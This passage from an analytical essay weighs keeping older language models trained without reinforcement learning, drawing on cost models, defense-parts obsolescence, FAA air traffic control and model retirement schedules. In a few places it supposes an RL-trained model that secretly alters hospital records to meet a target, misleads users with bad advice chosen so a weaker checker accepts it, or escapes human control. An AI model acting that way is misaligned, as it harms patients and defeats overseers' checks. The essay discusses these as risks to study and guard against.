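(e0 − e1) × L < q × C

The left side is the cost of the lag per consultation, and the right side is the risk the lag avoids. In an invented example, a hospital group's old model errs in 6% of consultations and the new one in 4%. Each error costs $5,000, so the lag costs $100 per consultation. C is $1 billion, perhaps for a model that secretly alters records across the whole group to meet a target.

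| q, per consultation (invented) | Risk avoided, q × C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $10 | new model |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 | equal |
| 1 in 1 million | $1,000 | old model |

At a million consultations a year, the middle row means one episode every ten years. Nobody can yet measure q, and all three rows fit what researchers know. Even if testers could recognize every episode, they would need to see none in 30 million consultations to show with 95% confidence that q is below 1 in 10 million.

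The answer also depends on who would bear C. If the hospital would bear only 1% of it, the hospital would switch to the old model only if q were above 1 in 100,000. If q were between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, the public would be better off with the old model, but the hospital would be better off with the new one. To switch in that case, the hospital would need some compensation or a law that also bound its competitors.

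Someone who fears that a model could escape human control might put C at $100 trillion, which lowers the break-even q to one in a trillion. At that level, almost any suspicion about RL would justify choosing the old model. But one hospital's choice removes little of that danger while other organizations keep using the stronger models, so the calculation should include only the part of C that the choice would prevent.

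Calibration can change which model is better, even when q is zero. Suppose users catch every error that comes with a warning of doubt. If the old model flags half its errors, 3% of consultations end in an uncaught error. If the new model flags a tenth of its errors, 3.6% do, so the old model is better. A new model trained to report its uncertainty honestly could just as easily reverse the result.

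### What professionals choose now

Professionals don't seem reluctant to use language models. Wu and colleagues report that 66% of American physicians use them, and that physicians routinely consult them for second opinions. Wu and colleagues attribute the growth in use partly to note-taking tools and partly to products that look up medical sources before answering. Those products also had the lowest rates of severe error in the tests, though the comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to the sources and how much to the underlying model. A tier of AI without reinforcement learning could use the same sources.

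Forecasters competing on ForecastBench also pick whatever scores best. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one leading entry as an ensemble of models and another as a mixture of the entrant's own models and commercial ones.

There is little public evidence on whether professionals deliberately stay on a fixed older model, or why. Software companies sometimes keep a dated version, but they do so to stop their product from changing unexpectedly, not because they prefer its training method. The existing evidence suggests that doctors care about sources and convenience, with no sign that they ask how a developer trained the model.

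### The tier as a second opinion

Supporters of the tier could reply that it doesn't have to replace the stronger model. It could give a second opinion or check the stronger model's answers, which takes less capability than producing them. Users would then get the stronger model's accuracy, and a person would review only the cases where the two disagree.

Comparing the two models' answers catches more errors if they make different mistakes. With the same invented error rates, the stronger model gets 40 answers in 1,000 wrong and the weaker one 60. Suppose they make the same mistake in 12 cases. They then disagree in 76 cases, 28 where the stronger model is wrong and 48 where the weaker one is. If a doctor settles each disagreement correctly, the errors fall from 40 to 12. If the models share 30 mistakes instead, the errors fall only to 30. This is the problem of common-cause failure again,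 and it may be serious here because both models learned from much the same text. There seem to be no published figures on how often RL-trained and non-RL models make the same mistakes.

The check also works only where the gap in ability is small. An ordinary chat model that solves 13% of competition mathematics problems would dispute nearly every correct answer from a model that solves 78%, and the reviewer would soon stop reading the disputes. This is a problem for frontier research help, but probably much less so for routine medical questions. Some answers, such as computer-checkable proofs, are easier to verify than to find, but ordinary software may be able to check those.

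People don't always use a second opinion well either. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI help. They did better with help but often left out valuable AI suggestions, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Adding the omitted suggestions to each physician's answer would have outscored both the physicians and those systems. Teams of AI models also did better than single general-purpose models, which supports getting a second opinion but not getting it from a weaker model.

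A second RL-trained model from another developer would catch more ordinary mistakes than a weaker non-RL one, unless its mistakes were much more like the first model's. The reason to prefer the non-RL model is the risk in q, since two RL-trained models might have learned similar bad goals. But a model that was deliberately misleading its users would have a reason to choose bad advice that a weaker checker would accept, such as omitting a test whose absence only a specialist would notice. The 12 shared mistakes in the example would then be a poor guide to what the checker would miss.

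## Keeping an old product supplied, supported and paid for

A hospital that wanted a non-RL model as a second opinion could use it only as long as somebody kept it running. Operators of aircraft and reactors have a similar problem with spare parts. After a few years, a chip's ordinary buyers switch to newer chips and its maker closes the production line, but the aircraft that contains it may have decades left to fly. Obsolescence management means finding out early which parts will become unavailable and deciding what to do about each one.

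### Finding the parts and choosing a remedy

The Defense Standardization Program Office's guidebook *SD-22* (2016) sets out the US Defense Department's method for dealing with parts that go out of production. The department has since updated it. DAU, the department's university for people who buy equipment, lists six steps: prepare, identify, assess, analyze, implement and strategize. A team lists the parts in a system, looks for ones that are going out of production, judges how much harm each loss would do, compares the remedies, carries out the cheapest adequate one and plans for the next loss.

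To forecast which parts will go out of production, engineers can ask suppliers about their plans, watch for notices that a maker is ending production, and check how long similar parts stayed on sale. If a flight computer contains 500 kinds of part, and each has a 5% chance of going out of production in a given year, the team should expect to lose 25 that year. The problem is worst for electronics. An Army engineering center estimated that 70% of the electronics the Defense Department buys are obsolete before the finished system enters service, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon acquisition chief signs new policy for managing loss of manufacturing*.

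IDA, a research institute that advises the department, gives an average cost for each remedy, in 2021 dollars.

| Remedy | What it involves | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approved item | Use another part that engineers have already approved | $1,165 |
| Life-of-need purchase | Buy enough for all the remaining years of service | $5,928 |
| Simple substitute | Use an existing part as it is | $14,247 |
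| Complex substitute | Adapt an existing part | $28,779 |
| Extended production | Pay the maker to continue | $28,850 |
| Repair or reclamation | Fix broken parts or take them from retired equipment | $73,637 |
| New item or source | Develop a new part or supplier | $742,333 |
| Redesign of the assembly | Design a new circuit board, for example | $1,237,793 |
| Redesign of the system | Replace the whole system | $11,652,368 |

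The figures come from a survey in 2013 and 2014, and some are rough. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), which ran the survey, put the average cost of a complex substitute between $14,800 and $36,000, with 95% confidence. The average for a life-of-need purchase is so low that it probably covers arranging the purchase but few of the parts. Still, the last remedy costs 10,000 times as much as the first, so a team can save a great deal by noticing a loss early, while the cheap remedies are still available. The difference may be larger for a flight computer or a reactor's protection system, because a substitute or redesign can also require new safety evidence.

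### Working out a final purchase

Before a production line closes, the maker usually lets customers place a last order, and each customer has to estimate how many parts it will ever need. Suppose 400 aircraft each have two flight computers, and each computer contains one copy of the chip. The aircraft fly 3,000 hours a year and should stay in service for 20 more years. If a chip fails once in 100,000 hours on average, the expected number of failures is

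400 × 2 × 3,000 × 20 ÷ 100,000 = 480

If failures are random and independent, the standard deviation of the number of failures is the square root of 480, or about 22. For a 99% chance of having enough, the buyer adds 2.33 standard deviations and needs about 531 chips. If one chip in 20 spoils in storage, the order rises to 559.

That margin covers bad luck but not wrong estimates. If the airlines keep the aircraft for 25 years, they should expect 600 failures. If the chips instead fail 50% more often than estimated, they should expect 720. Either error would use up the stock, and such errors are common because owners often extend the life of old equipment.

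Buying too many chips is much cheaper than buying too few. At a hypothetical price of $200 each, 559 chips cost about $112,000, while redesigning the circuit board costs $1.24 million on average. Another 100 chips would cost $20,000, which is worth paying if they lower the chance of a redesign by more than 1.6 percentage points. Small fleets need proportionally larger reserves. Four such aircraft would have about five failures in 20 years on average, but their owner would need 11 chips for the same 99% chance of having enough.

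A stored chip that doesn't deteriorate stays as reliable as its record suggests. Software doesn't, even if nobody changes it, because attackers keep finding flaws in it, as happens with hospital scanners that run unsupported operating systems.

### Who pays

Airlines and utilities pay for much of this themselves, because regulators don't let them install unapproved substitutes. They pass on what they can to passengers and electricity customers. A supplier can charge them high prices because they depend on it, but their dependence doesn't oblige it to stay in business. Governments pay through defense budgets and sometimes share a private operator's costs, as with Limerick's new controls.

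A government can also subsidize the factory. In December 2023 the US Commerce Department announced its first proposed award under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that supports American chip production. The award was for a BAE Systems plant in Nashua, New Hampshire, that uses older manufacturing processes. According to NIST, the Commerce agency that published the terms, the project would replace aging tools and quadruple the output of chips for military systems, including the F-35 fighter. The final award was up to $35.5 million, about a third of the project's expected cost of $105 million. NIST also expects the plant to serve commercial customers such as satellite communications companies. The plant makes microwave chips for handling radio signals, so the award doesn't support processors like the RAD750. But the government is paying to keep an older process available and increase its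 capacity when too few customers would do so.

Makers of hardened processors keep their costs down by reusing designs that a mass market has already paid for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a processor costs $500 million to design and sells 50 million copies. The design adds $10 to the price of each. A company that spent the same amount designing a processor only for spacecraft and sold 150 would have to recover $3.3 million per chip. If it licensed the finished design instead and spent $30 million on hardening, it would have to recover only $200,000 per chip. BAE's use of the PowerPC 750 followed this logic. In NASA's arrangement with Microchip, the space design comes first, and Microchip hopes to sell it to larger markets afterwards.

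Reuse could help a non-RL tier even more. If pretraining takes most of the computing, as it did for Olmo 3, a developer that pretrains a model to sell an RL-trained version has already paid for most of a non-RL version. Buyers of the non-RL tier would then depend on a company whose main business is the RL-trained version.

### American air traffic control

American air traffic control shows what happens when the owner puts off these remedies. *Air Traffic Control* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the FAA rated 51 of the 138 systems it runs unsustainable in 2023. The reasons included outdated functions and missing spare parts. Some replacements were 10 to 13 years away, and the FAA had no plans to replace three systems that were at least 30 years old. It rated another 54 systems potentially unsustainable. According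 to GAO, the FAA made this assessment after the failure of an aging system shut down the national airspace.

Newark showed the consequences for a single airport. In July 2024 the FAA moved the controllers who handle Newark's traffic from New York to Philadelphia, but their radar data still came from New York over telecommunications lines. The controllers lost radar and radio contact for up to about 90 seconds on April 28, 2025, and again lost contact on May 9. No aircraft collided, but several controllers took leave because of the stress, and airlines cancelled many flights in the following weeks.

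The same facility had another failure on September 21, 2026, when a circuit failed and officials tried to switch to the backup. They found that a railway construction crew had accidentally cut it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The FAA had to pause flights at several airports in the Northeast. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the failure showed the need to replace outdated infrastructure. But the backup was a fiber-optic line, the type the FAA is installing, and a new one is just as easy to cut. AVweb's *FAA Modernization Is Getting Smarter, Faster And More Expensive* reports that the backup was already down when the main circuit failed, so the FAA also needed a better way to detect when a backup has failed.

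In July 2025 Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion for a replacement program, whose first phase covers communications, radar and weather systems and should finish by December 2028. According to AVweb's *Bedford*, Bedford has since told Congress that the first phase will cost $16 billion, and the FAA's regular equipment budget will cover the difference. A second phase, for the software that tracks aircraft, needs about $10.2 billion more and has no start date.

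Progress on the copper lines is the most encouraging. The FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 by May 2026, about half, and reported replacing more than 64% of the copper network by September 1. Radar is much further behind. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* reported that installations were 1.6% complete and that supply problems, tariffs and damaged units had pushed the schedule back to September 2028. *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA was also considering a smaller role for Peraton, which it had hired eight months earlier on a $1.5 billion contract to integrate the new systems.

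GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) found that the FAA had no reliable estimate of the program's lifetime cost. The FAA also had 11,389 project schedules and no master schedule, so crews for different projects may arrive at the same control center at times that disrupt controllers' work. GAO still wants the FAA to move quickly. The FAA waited until parts were unavailable and few people understood the old technology, which ruled out most of the cheaper remedies. It now has to replace many systems at once while controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day.

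### How long developers keep a model available

AI companies retire their models far sooner. Most customers of commercial models don't have their own copy. They send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer decides when access ends.

| Model | Released | End of ordinary access | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | 4½ |
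| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| davinci-002 | August 2023 | September 2026 | 37 |

The two models closest to a non-RL tier are at opposite ends of the table. GPT-4.5, which relied on larger pretraining, lasted less than five months. Davinci-002, a base model, fits the tier's strict definition, and its training text ends in September 2021, according to OpenAI's *davinci-002*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as September 28, 2026, and recommends GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini as replacements. Neither would suit a customer who had chosen davinci-002 for its training method.

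OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring most models, though preview models may get only two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days. A medical device maker that had to test a replacement and get a new clearance could need more time than either company gives. If a scanner lasts 20 years and each model lasts 14 months, the manufacturer would go through about 17 models.

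Vendors differ in how they handle requests to retired models. Anthropic's return an error, while Google automatically sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Redirecting requests keeps a chatbot working, but a device could start giving advice from a model that nobody had tested in it. For a safety-critical product, an error is the better outcome, much as a reactor channel that loses power counts as a vote for shutdown.

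Published dates can change too. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed October 16 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September, Google said that the 2.5 models weren't deprecated and that it would serve existing users until further notice. On November 2, Google said it would reroute requests from December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements.

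Some customers can pay to delay a model's retirement. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, resells models and charges more for some older ones during a final period of at least three months, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. The blog Barking Iguana lists the higher price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the original. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or, for some, only 45 days.

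### Why old models cost money, and what preserving them achieves

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Each model needs chips with its parameters loaded, even when few people use it. Suppose a model needs two servers with eight chips each, so that it stays available if one server fails, and each chip costs $2 an hour. The servers then cost about $280,000 a year. That is $2.80 per million tokens if customers use 100 billion tokens a year, but $280 per million if they use only 1 billion.

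Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the parameters) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also hopes to make past models available again someday. Storing the weights prevents their permanent loss at little cost, but customers can't run a model that Anthropic only keeps in storage, and the promise would end with the company.

Open weights give the customer more control. Manufacturers of critical equipment like to have a second source, another company that can supply the same part. If a model's weights are public, the customer can keep a copy and hire any hosting company with suitable chips. The copy is exact, unlike most second-source chips, and the customer can confirm this by comparing its checksum, a short number calculated from the file, with the original's. But two hosts may round the parameters differently or use different software, so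 the customer should also run a fixed set of test questions on both. No one has a duty to fix an open-weight model, though.

### The running costs of a non-RL tier

A maintained tier would need new knowledge, so its developer would have to pretrain again, or at least continue training on recent text. The developer would also have to respond to new ways around the model's safeguards and to flaws in the software that runs the model. New chips may require different software, and the model may give slightly different answers on them. Somebody has to repeat the tests after each change.

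The earlier figures allow a rough cost estimate for a small model. At $2 per GPU hour, pretraining a model like the larger Olmo 3 costs about $2 million. A round of 4.6 million test trials costs about $152,000, including up to $60,000 for experts to check the flagged answers at $150 an hour. The estimate assumes that the maintained tier gets a new model and three security fixes every year, with a round of tests after each. The frozen copy gets one round every five years, when its chips are replaced.

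| Yearly cost | Maintained tier | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining for new knowledge | $2,000,000 | none |
| Tests | $608,000 | $30,000 |
| Two servers | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Total | about $2.9 million | about $310,000 |

If 100 hospitals shared the costs, the maintained tier would cost each of them about $29,000 a year and the frozen copy about $3,100. The estimate leaves out salaries and new chat data. Pretraining experiments like those the Olmo team ran could triple the first line, and a model near the frontier would cost far more. If experts had to judge every answer, a single round of tests would cost about $57 million, more than everything else in the table.

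The frozen copy saves nearly all the pretraining and most of the testing, and it can build up a service history because it never changes. But it misses out on new knowledge, safeguards trained into newer models, and any improvement that would keep it from falling further behind. Software around the model could make up for some of this by looking up current drug information or blocking known attacks, but somebody would have to maintain and test that software.

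A frozen copy will also run into hardware problems eventually. Its owner could make a final purchase of spare chips. If 5% of the 16 chips failed each year, the owner should expect 16 failures in 20 years and would need 26 spares to be 99% sure of having enough. Moving the model to newer chips would probably be cheaper, since they should run it faster and use less electricity, but the owner would have to check that the model's answers hadn't changed in ways that matter.

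It is unclear whether any organization pays for a maintained non-RL tier. The Allen Institute for AI comes close to supplying one, because it publishes the pre-RL versions of Olmo 3 and their data. But it releases them as stages in building a reasoning model, which doesn't commit it to years of fixes. Google DeepMind made versions of Gemini without RL, but for a research comparison rather than for customers. LawZero is developing a predictor without agency, but this is a new kind of system. Hospitals or governments that wanted a non-RL tier could start from an open model such as Olmo, but they would have to pay for the updates and tests themselves. They could also try to persuade a commercial developer to keep selling its pre-RL versions.
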